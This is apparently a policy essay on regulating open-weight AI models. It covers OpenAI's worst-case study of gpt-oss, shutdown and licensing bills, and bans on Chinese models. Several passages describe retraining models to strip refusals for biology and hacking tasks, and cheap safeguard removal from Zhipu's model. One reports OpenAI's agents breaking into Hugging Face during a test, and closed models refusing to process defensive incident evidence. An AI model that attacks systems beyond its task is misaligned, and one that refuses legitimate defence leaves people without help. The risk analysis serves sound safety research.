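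The team compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a persistent user might get by jailbreaking it. The team also used the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, as a reference point. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

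The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 on all but one of the team's own biology tests. The hacking version barely improved, because the original model had never refused those tasks and mostly failed through poor general skills such as time management. Without hints, every model failed in simulated attacks on whole networks.

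The biology version generally outperformed the open-weight models. But on most of the tests, at least one of those three models already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High, and the company published the gpt-oss weights but not the malicious versions.

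The comparison with the open-weight models matters more for a release decision. OpenAI can ban o3 users or switch o3 off, so a weaker model with published weights may still be the most dangerous model that nobody can switch off.

The team retrained only gpt-oss, so the rival models looked weaker in its tests than they would if an attacker retrained them. The study therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. In other ways it may have understated the danger, because the team had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools. The team acknowledges that extra training on biology texts might have achieved more. Attackers can also apply any training method invented later to the file that OpenAI published in 2025.

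A license could require developers to filter training data, a safeguard that stays with the weights when they are copied. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. But o4-mini, a hosted model trained without those cuts, did no better on the biology tests after the team removed refusals from both models. The filtering apparently had little effect, although the team thinks this may also mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing data.

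### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats; and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

SecureBio also helped test the models. On its biology tests, the worst-case versions on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for those tests, so the independent evidence on gpt-oss's lead over open-weight rivals covers only DeepSeek.

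METR (2025) describes the limits of its review. OpenAI would consider only testing suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft, which METR says did not change its conclusions. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent recommendations.

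Its remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. This mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, so the fourth, a test of protocol errors, was apparently the reason it was not rated High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders who read the scores therefore cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

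METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one release to the next. Failing that, developers could update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing. A licensing agency could easily require this, and it would have to set thresholds anyway if it wanted its refusals to survive a court challenge.

METR also points to a case outside OpenAI's threat model. A biology company might extensively retrain the model for good reasons and then publish the improved weights, perhaps without realizing it had made them more dangerous. OpenAI's tests would not have covered that derivative model, and nobody would have had to approve it.

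When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss retrained to classify content, it relied on the study's worst-case findings. It reasoned that they still applied because the new training had included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. That reasoning is sensible for a small change by the original developer, but the biology company could not make the same argument.

The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* again finds limited net new harm from the release. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web project Drupal, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making mass-casualty harm much easier, though he expects that one eventually will. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can monitor private use.

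### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

OpenAI's argument for publishing was partly about marginal risk. The US government had examined that idea a year earlier in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, and it wrote the report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It counted a risk as marginal only if three conditions held:

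1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when a company keeps them closed.
2. The risk is greater than the one from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines.
3. The risk goes beyond what models with published weights already pose.

NTIA included the third condition because weights are hard to "un-release". A restriction works best on unpublished models, so the regulator needs to know what the next model would add to those already in circulation.

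The same gpt-oss weights would have looked like a larger step beyond existing open models if OpenAI had decided on the release earlier. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and their scores strengthened OpenAI's case that gpt-oss would add little to what was already available. A regulator judging only marginal risk might therefore refuse a model in June and approve it in August because a foreign rival had published something similar in July.

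Small increases in capability also add up. Suppose a regulator approves any model that is no more than 5% more capable of some harmful task than the best one already public, and each new release goes right up to the limit. After 15 releases, the best public model is about twice as capable as at the start (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), though every release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging absolute risk as well. NTIA says that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

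NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to gather evidence, compare it with set thresholds and restrict access if the risks grew, but it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report.

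The report acknowledged a problem with its own advice. Most research on what models can do uses models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. OpenAI's study was one way to avoid this problem, since it produced evidence about how a model could be misused before OpenAI released it.

### One-time permission and continuing license

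After OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could correct that decision only by publishing something else. The NRC could have reversed Peach Bottom's staged restart at any step. A continuing license lets a regulator approve something on incomplete evidence because it will keep receiving more and can act on it. Publishing the weights removes much of the ability to act on later evidence.

| What a continuing license relies on | With a hosted model | Does it survive publication? |
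|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The provider sees how customers use the model and can report misuse | Partly. The developer can pass on what others tell it but sees nothing of private use |
| New conditions | The provider changes its safeguards for every user at once | Only for new versions and for companies that host the model. Downloaded copies stay the same |
| Suspension | The provider stops the service | No. The developer stops supplying the model, but copies still run |
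| Repeated testing | The regulator needs access from the provider | Yes. Anyone with the file can test it, though a bad result removes no copies |
| Penalties on the developer | The regulator can fine it or limit its other models | Yes, but they affect only what the developer does next |

Whatever a statute called it, permission to publish gpt-oss would therefore have worked as a one-time release permission. With open weights, a regulator has to do nearly all of its work before the release. It has to consider retrained versions as well as the submitted one, and how people will use the model over years. Because it cannot plan to fix mistakes later, it has more reason to refuse when the evidence is unclear.

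### How much openness must be worth

How much stricter the test should be depends on how much harm withdrawal could have prevented. Suppose a developer can either host a model or publish it. Let p be the chance that the model proves dangerous, L the harm it would then do over its lifetime if nobody stopped it, and f the share of that harm done before the provider withdraws a hosted version.

If the developer hosts the model, the expected harm is p × f × L. If it publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the expected harm is p × L. Publishing therefore adds p(1 − f)L in expected harm, and is worthwhile only if the added benefits of openness are greater than that.

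If p = 1%, L = 100 and f = 0.1, the expected harm is 0.1 with hosting and 1 with publication, so publication must add more than 0.9 in benefits. If the unit is a billion dollars, the model could do $100 billion of harm, and publication would have to bring over $900 million more in benefits than hosting.

Now suppose people would do four-fifths of the harm anyway, using models that are already public. Only the remaining fifth is marginal, so the threshold falls to 0.18. The dispute over comparison models matters so much because, with the same p and L, a developer that persuades a regulator that its model adds only a fifth of the harm has to meet a threshold one-fifth as high.

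The threshold also depends on how well a regulator can control hosted models. If the regulator is slow and half the harm happens before withdrawal, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If there is a 10% chance that withdrawal fails because a thief takes the weights before anyone notices the danger, it falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A government that can switch off a hosted model within days, as with Claude Fable 5, therefore has a stronger reason to object to publishing weights than one that cannot.

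The formula leaves out a great deal, including how to estimate its inputs. Wallace and colleagues measured test scores, and there is no agreed way to convert those into a probability of disaster. If p could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the threshold could range from 0.09 to 9.

It also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000, because the expected loss is the same. If the larger loss means mass deaths, most governments would work harder to avoid it, and they would be right to, because a society can recover from many moderate losses but perhaps not from that one.

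A hosted model can also be withdrawn by mistake. Fable 5's customers lost access to it for 18 days over a danger that Anthropic says was minor. Solaiman and colleagues count keeping the same version and not depending on an outside provider as benefits of running a model locally. The formula counts the harm that withdrawal prevents but not the harm that a mistaken withdrawal causes.

The developer and its users get most of the benefit of openness, while strangers may suffer much of the harm. A company weighing only its own gains would therefore publish too readily even if it used the formula correctly, which is a reason to have a regulator decide.

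Finally, the formula compares publishing now with hosting forever, but a developer can also host a model now and publish it later, after learning more.

### How strict the test should be

Open weights let a hospital or bank use a model without sending its data to another company. They also let academics and nonprofits study safety on models they could not afford to train, and NTIA expects network defenders to benefit too. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, and suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where money is short and privacy matters.

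Quantifying these benefits is about as hard as estimating p. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from neighboring fields. They cite a projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Such software had decades to spread, and the figure covers far more than any single model, so a regulator can't use it to estimate what one release is worth.

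Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of sending people to another country or website. Otherwise he would let the developer publish and put duties on whoever still controls something. Repositories would have to state where a file came from, companies that build products would be responsible for what the model may do, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He also worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition.

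Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. They also complain that one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

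Much of this disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. That hardly matters for gpt-oss, which would probably have satisfied both rules. OpenAI had evidence that the model was below the company's danger level, and similar models were already public. If a stronger model's evaluations were inconclusive, Buytaert's rule would allow its release and Özcan and colleagues' would not.

The case for putting the burden on the developer seems stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic and the model is clearly ahead of anything public. The developer has the weights, staff and money to run a worst-case study, and a wrong refusal does less damage than a wrong release because the regulator can reverse it next month. But the case weakens quickly as similar models appear elsewhere, because a refusal then delays the benefits and prevents little harm. This is a serious objection for any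 country whose rivals publish strong models.

### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, checking for problems each time before widening access. It might first let a few outside researchers test the model, then offer it to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. NTIA lists mandatory staged release among a government's options and notes that careful research at each stage can take weeks, months or sometimes years.

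Suppose six months of hosting would expose 60% of dangerous models. The chance of publishing a dangerous one would then fall from 1% to about 0.4%, and the threshold in the formula would fall from 0.9 to about 0.36 if L and f stayed the same. But people who need the weights would have to wait half a year.

It is unknown whether hosting would expose that many. A provider can see what customers ask for and whether they get around the safeguards, but not what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. Staging can therefore supplement a worst-case study but can't replace one. Early stages that hand out weights also risk a leak, as happened with LLaMA's limited release.

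A developer can also wait to release weights with a given ability until hosted models have offered that ability for some time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. NTIA wanted the government to track that lag because the abilities of closed models are an early sign of what open ones will soon be able to do. OpenAI roughly followed this order with gpt-oss, whose larger model approached the performance of o4-mini, which OpenAI already offered. Experience with o4-mini could reveal dangers at that level of ability, provided someone had also checked what retraining would add.

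Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* reports that the staged launch of the hosted GPT-5.6 ended in July 2026. OpenAI could still have limited access to the smaller group of users again after that, but it could not do so with a model whose weights it had published. A law that required staged release would therefore need a separate approval before the weights were published, based on incident reports from the hosted period and a new worst-case study using the best retraining methods available by then.

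## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek: open-weight models published from another country

A rule that requires approval before publication binds only developers whom the regulator can punish. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models that people use worldwide, and no American or European regulator has licensed those models. A government outside China therefore has no license to revoke, but it can still act against a developer's online service and against companies in its own territory that distribute, rent out or use the model.

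### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its launch, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies that run the service how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that EU privacy law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores.

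On January 30 the authority found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that people who had already registered could still log in through the website. It ruled the same day that EU law applied because the companies were serving people in Italy. The ruling, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), lists several violations. The privacy policy was only in English, the companies kept users' data in China, and they had appointed no representative in the EU. The authority ordered them to "definitively limit" their processing of the data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The order took effect when the companies received it, and violating it could bring criminal penalties and fines.

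The order thus applied to a service, as a deployment license would. The app had disappeared a day earlier, presumably because the authority's questions prompted the companies to act. The authority had little power over two companies in China that said its law did not apply to them. Anthropic, by contrast, had to obey the Commerce Department or face penalties at home.

DeepSeek had already published the weights of its V3 model, and the order does not mention them. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* describes DeepSeek as a developer of open-source language models, but the authority considered only how the companies handled people's data. When someone in Milan runs a downloaded copy on her own computer, nothing she types reaches DeepSeek, so the company does no processing that the authority could limit. An Italian business that used such a copy to handle customer records would itself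 be responsible for that under the same privacy law.

This is a good outcome for a privacy regulator, because running the model locally removes the main danger. Local use would be a problem for a regulator worried about what a model can help people do, because the regulator can't see it. The EU AI Act has since given the European Commission powers over foreign developers' models as well as their handling of data.

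### Kimi K3's release

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only through its own service. It promised to publish the weights on July 27 and put a countdown on Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that on July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies need a license to export controlled American goods to foreign organizations on the Entity List.

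Moonshot denied the accusation, and several researchers doubted that it had had enough time, because the June shutdown meant Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. Kratsios has not published his evidence. Eleven days' notice and public threats from two senior officials did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights on July 27 as planned.

Only China's government could have required Moonshot to get permission before publishing Kimi K3's weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported on July 24 that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

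The release mattered because K3 was close to the frontier. In late July, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it about three points below the strongest closed model on its index. In Moonshot's own testing, K3 matched Fable 5 on some programming tests but scored ten points lower on a hard general-knowledge exam taken without tools.

### Copying K3 and running it

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights stored at four bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the storage format adds an eight-bit scaling number for every 32 weights.

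A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, transfers 1.4 terabytes in about 3.1 hours and the full download in about 3.5 hours. The files fit on a two-terabyte drive.

Running the model is much harder. It requires accelerators, the specialized processors that do the arithmetic for AI models, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes at least 18 of them, and the full 1.56 terabytes would take 20. The model also needs memory for the conversation itself. Servers usually come with eight accelerators, so a buyer would need three servers. At Solaiman and colleagues' $25,000 per processor, the 24 accelerators would cost $600,000, three times their figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

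Newer hardware makes this easier. Dell lists K3 as ready to run on one of its servers with Nvidia's B300 processors, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so six of them could hold the file. K3 also uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The next token may use different weights, so all of them must be available, but a user who accepts slow answers can keep most of them in cheaper ordinary memory.

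Someone can therefore get a copy of K3 in an afternoon, but needs a data center to serve it to thousands of people. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, put K3's downloads from Hugging Face at 968,000 by early August. Most of these were probably not complete copies, since Hugging Face normally counts requests for a small settings file, and 968,000 full downloads would have transferred about 1.5 million terabytes in a week. But if even one in a hundred was complete, there were nearly 10,000 copies, too many for a recall to succeed.

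### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US law could make it delete Moonshot's page and all exact copies. People who had not yet downloaded K3 would lose the easiest way to get it. But K3's model card also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site that a US order would not bind, and anyone with the file could share it by torrent. Opponents would probably also challenge the law on free speech grounds.

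Cloud companies are a better target because few users own enough hardware to run K3. On July 27 seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Databricks, an American data company, has terms for offering Moonshot's models directly to its customers. If the United States barred American companies from renting out K3, those customers would lose it as quickly as Fable 5's customers lost that model. They could switch to a provider in another country, unless that country had joined the ban.

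The ban would be harder to enforce against a company that rents bare machines and loads the weights itself. The cloud provider can see that a customer is using its processors but may not know which model is running. Companies that buy their own servers would be even harder to find.

Moonshot has some control over the large hosts too. Under K3's terms of use, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

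If Treasury sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, a large American cloud company could not sign the agreement this clause requires. A company running K3 only for its own work needs no agreement and pays Moonshot nothing, so sanctions would affect it much less.

An Entity List designation would do even less. ComplexDiscovery explains that it mainly restricts what others may send to the listed company, while a published model goes from the company to others. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is already on the list and still publishes its weights. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026, one day after Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, and Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models".

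### App stores and government purchasing

Apple and Google control most of what people outside China can easily install on a phone, so a regulator needs only those two companies' cooperation to get an app removed. Removal affects ordinary users who want a chatbot and have never heard of weights. It does not affect people who use the website, as the Italian authority found, or people who use another company's app that runs the same model.

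A government can also refuse to buy a model. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies on July 24, 2026, to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order, made public on October 19, also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems fall under separate authorities. Agencies may request exceptions, for example if removal would disrupt critical work.

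The order also applies to contractors. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many companies that sell to civilian agencies must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them on a contract. They have three business days to report anything they find. Companies that want federal work therefore have to check their own software, which the government could not do by itself.

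Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects account details and stores prompts on servers in China. Those reasons do not apply to a copy running on an agency's own computers. The department also said the models may contain malware or other security flaws, but the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order covers local copies anyway, which is easier to administer than asking every agency to prove where its prompts go.

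The Department of Homeland Security's order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies does not cover K3. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. Yet ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had linked six Chinese companies, including K3's developer, Moonshot, to large-scale distillation of American models.

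Derivative models make even the ban on DeepSeek hard to apply. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten launched in March as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. A US agency buying a Japanese model would have had no obvious reason to check those files. DeepSeek's family of derivatives is far from the largest. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

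### Companies that use the models

Two House committees spent seven months in 2026 investigating how American companies use Chinese models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports some of their findings. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

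Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A regulator looking for payments or contracts would find none. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

A regulator can still reach companies like Airbnb, because they have American offices, lawyers and shareholders. If Congress made it unlawful to use Qwen, Airbnb would stop. Small firms with a copy on one machine would be much harder to find, and criminals would have no reason to comply.

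Pressure may be enough to make some large companies stop using Chinese open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a programming tool whose developers built its model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" these models because of "geopolitical risk", though nobody had ordered it to. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so Cursor has a substitute that Airbnb and DoorDash lack.

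### The argument over a ban

In July 2026, as officials threatened action over K3, two groups of companies lobbied against restrictions. Nearly 200 startups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump on July 22, arguing that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and to address unlawful distillation through targeted laws and commercial rules.

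The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 77 within days. OpenAI and Google signed late, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Many signatories had money at stake, above all Nvidia, which sells the processors needed to run a model privately. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization that considers the Chinese models a real threat, complains that the letter does not mention China. Its analyst opposes both a ban and inaction, and would rather weaken China's AI developers directly.

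Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He disputed the letter's claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He also called for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

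An incident that month supported the signatories' case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model to help contain the attack after the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence, because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. If Hugging Face had relied only on hosted models, their providers' safeguards would have slowed its response.

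MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open weights but wants the government to test open and closed models alike and outlaw any that fail. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

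MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images although some criminals get them anyway. He sees it as an advantage that outlawing dangerous models would "drive them underground", because ordinary companies and users avoid the dark web. He adds that bad actors would still need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and that a US ban can cover both.

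MacCarthy is probably right about most users, since anyone who cannot rent K3 from an ordinary company must find about 20 accelerators to run it. But he overstates his case when he writes that bad actors "would have to" go through such companies. They could use ModelScope, a torrent or a cloud company abroad, and a foreign intelligence service has its own computers. His answer to this is cooperation with China, which he thinks is possible where both countries fear the same narrow danger.

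Peng's objection is strongest after publication. If K3 had failed a test in August, its weights would already have spread. A review before July 27 would have needed consent from Moonshot or Beijing. MacCarthy suggests requiring developers to comply with US safety rules if they want to sell to Americans. That might persuade Moonshot, which wants large American cloud companies as customers. It would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't care who uses them.

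How much a ban would achieve also depends on marginal risk, since forbidding K3 does little if an equally capable model is easy to download. By September Zhipu had published a more worrying open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China write in the foreword to their report that an American frontier developer found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the foreword, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing. The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from a competitor of Zhipu's, though the US standards agency NIST also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

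The foreword also cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have cut off the attacker's access to the model only if the tool relied on DeepSeek's hosted service.

### The House report of November 2026

The two committees published their report on November 20 under the names of their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Its first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but "much of that use is hard to track".

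The figure that attracted most attention, which Uren (2026) reports from the committees' work, is that 60% of token requests from the United States on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore between 30% and 60%. This fits The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which gives Chinese models 30% to 46% of the service's weekly traffic since early February, up from an average of 11% the year before.

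Neither number covers the whole American economy. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around between models, so they probably use Chinese models more than other businesses do. But the committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the total, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers never appears in OpenRouter's records. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, for example, would not show up there. The true share could be higher or lower, and nobody has the records to determine which.

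The committees attribute the demand largely to price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. They did not work out what companies pay to run Chinese models on their own machines.

The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about them in 2012, but American carriers kept buying the equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI will be harder, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. They are right that the copies are hard to find, but replacing a model looks easier than replacing equipment on cell towers. DoorDash expected its hardest case to take six months, and the work needs no tower crews.

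The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would extend the restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers, bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Airbnb could still run Qwen under these measures. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the committees want an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help with cases like Rakuten's, provided suppliers know which models they have built on and report them honestly.

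The committees' other main proposal is to give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers, so that companies have a domestic open-weight model worth switching to. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report, because efforts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as hoped. The proposal would reduce American dependence on China, but the government would be sponsoring models that it also could not recall. The government could at least require a worst-case study before paying for their release, which it could not require of Moonshot.

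## The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act: shutdown orders in two US bills

American officials have more power over American developers than over Moonshot, but when they wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, they had to use an export rule. On July 23, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government shutdown powers written for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the June order, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a longer bill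 about safety plans, audits and emergency orders.

Both bills rely on orders to companies rather than requiring developers to get permission before publishing a model. Their effect on open-weight models therefore depends on which companies an order can bind and what it can do about copies.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed an earlier shutdown requirement in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. An early version defined this to include all copies and derivative models. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off a file on someone else's computer. Wiener then narrowed the definition to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer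 controlled.

Developers could meet the narrower duty, but one that had published its weights could do so by switching off only its own servers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

### Whom the Kill Switch Act covers

The secretary of homeland security would run the federal scheme through CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a covered company must meet three conditions:

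1. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
2. It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism.
3. Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside this definition. The examples listed before "similar mechanism" are ways to use a model without having a copy of it, which suggests that the phrase doesn't cover a download page, though someone could argue that it does. A publisher of free weights doesn't operate the copies that other people run, and it may earn little from them directly.

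A cloud company that rents out someone else's open-weight model could be covered, because the definition does not require it to have developed the system. But it would need $500 million a year in revenue from that one system. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, that would take about 33 trillion output tokens a year, and at least seven companies were already sharing K3's customers on the day Moonshot published the weights.

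The revenue condition could also exclude the newest hosted models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from that model in 2025. On a literal reading, which counts only revenue from the system itself, the act would not have applied to Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. The department might instead add up a company's revenue from all its large models, which would probably bring Anthropic under the act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) uses the literal reading.

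The rulemaking clause could change much of this. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems, considering, among other factors, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". A future secretary could therefore extend the act to publishers of weights or exclude them.

The secretary cannot remove the act's exemption for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use, because the rulemaking clause preserves it. Meta's original terms for LLaMA forbade commercial use, so a similar release could stay exempt under any new definition.

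### What a company must be able to switch off

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving customers to an earlier version would help a hospital or utility that has built its software on a model, since a sudden shutdown could also cause harm.

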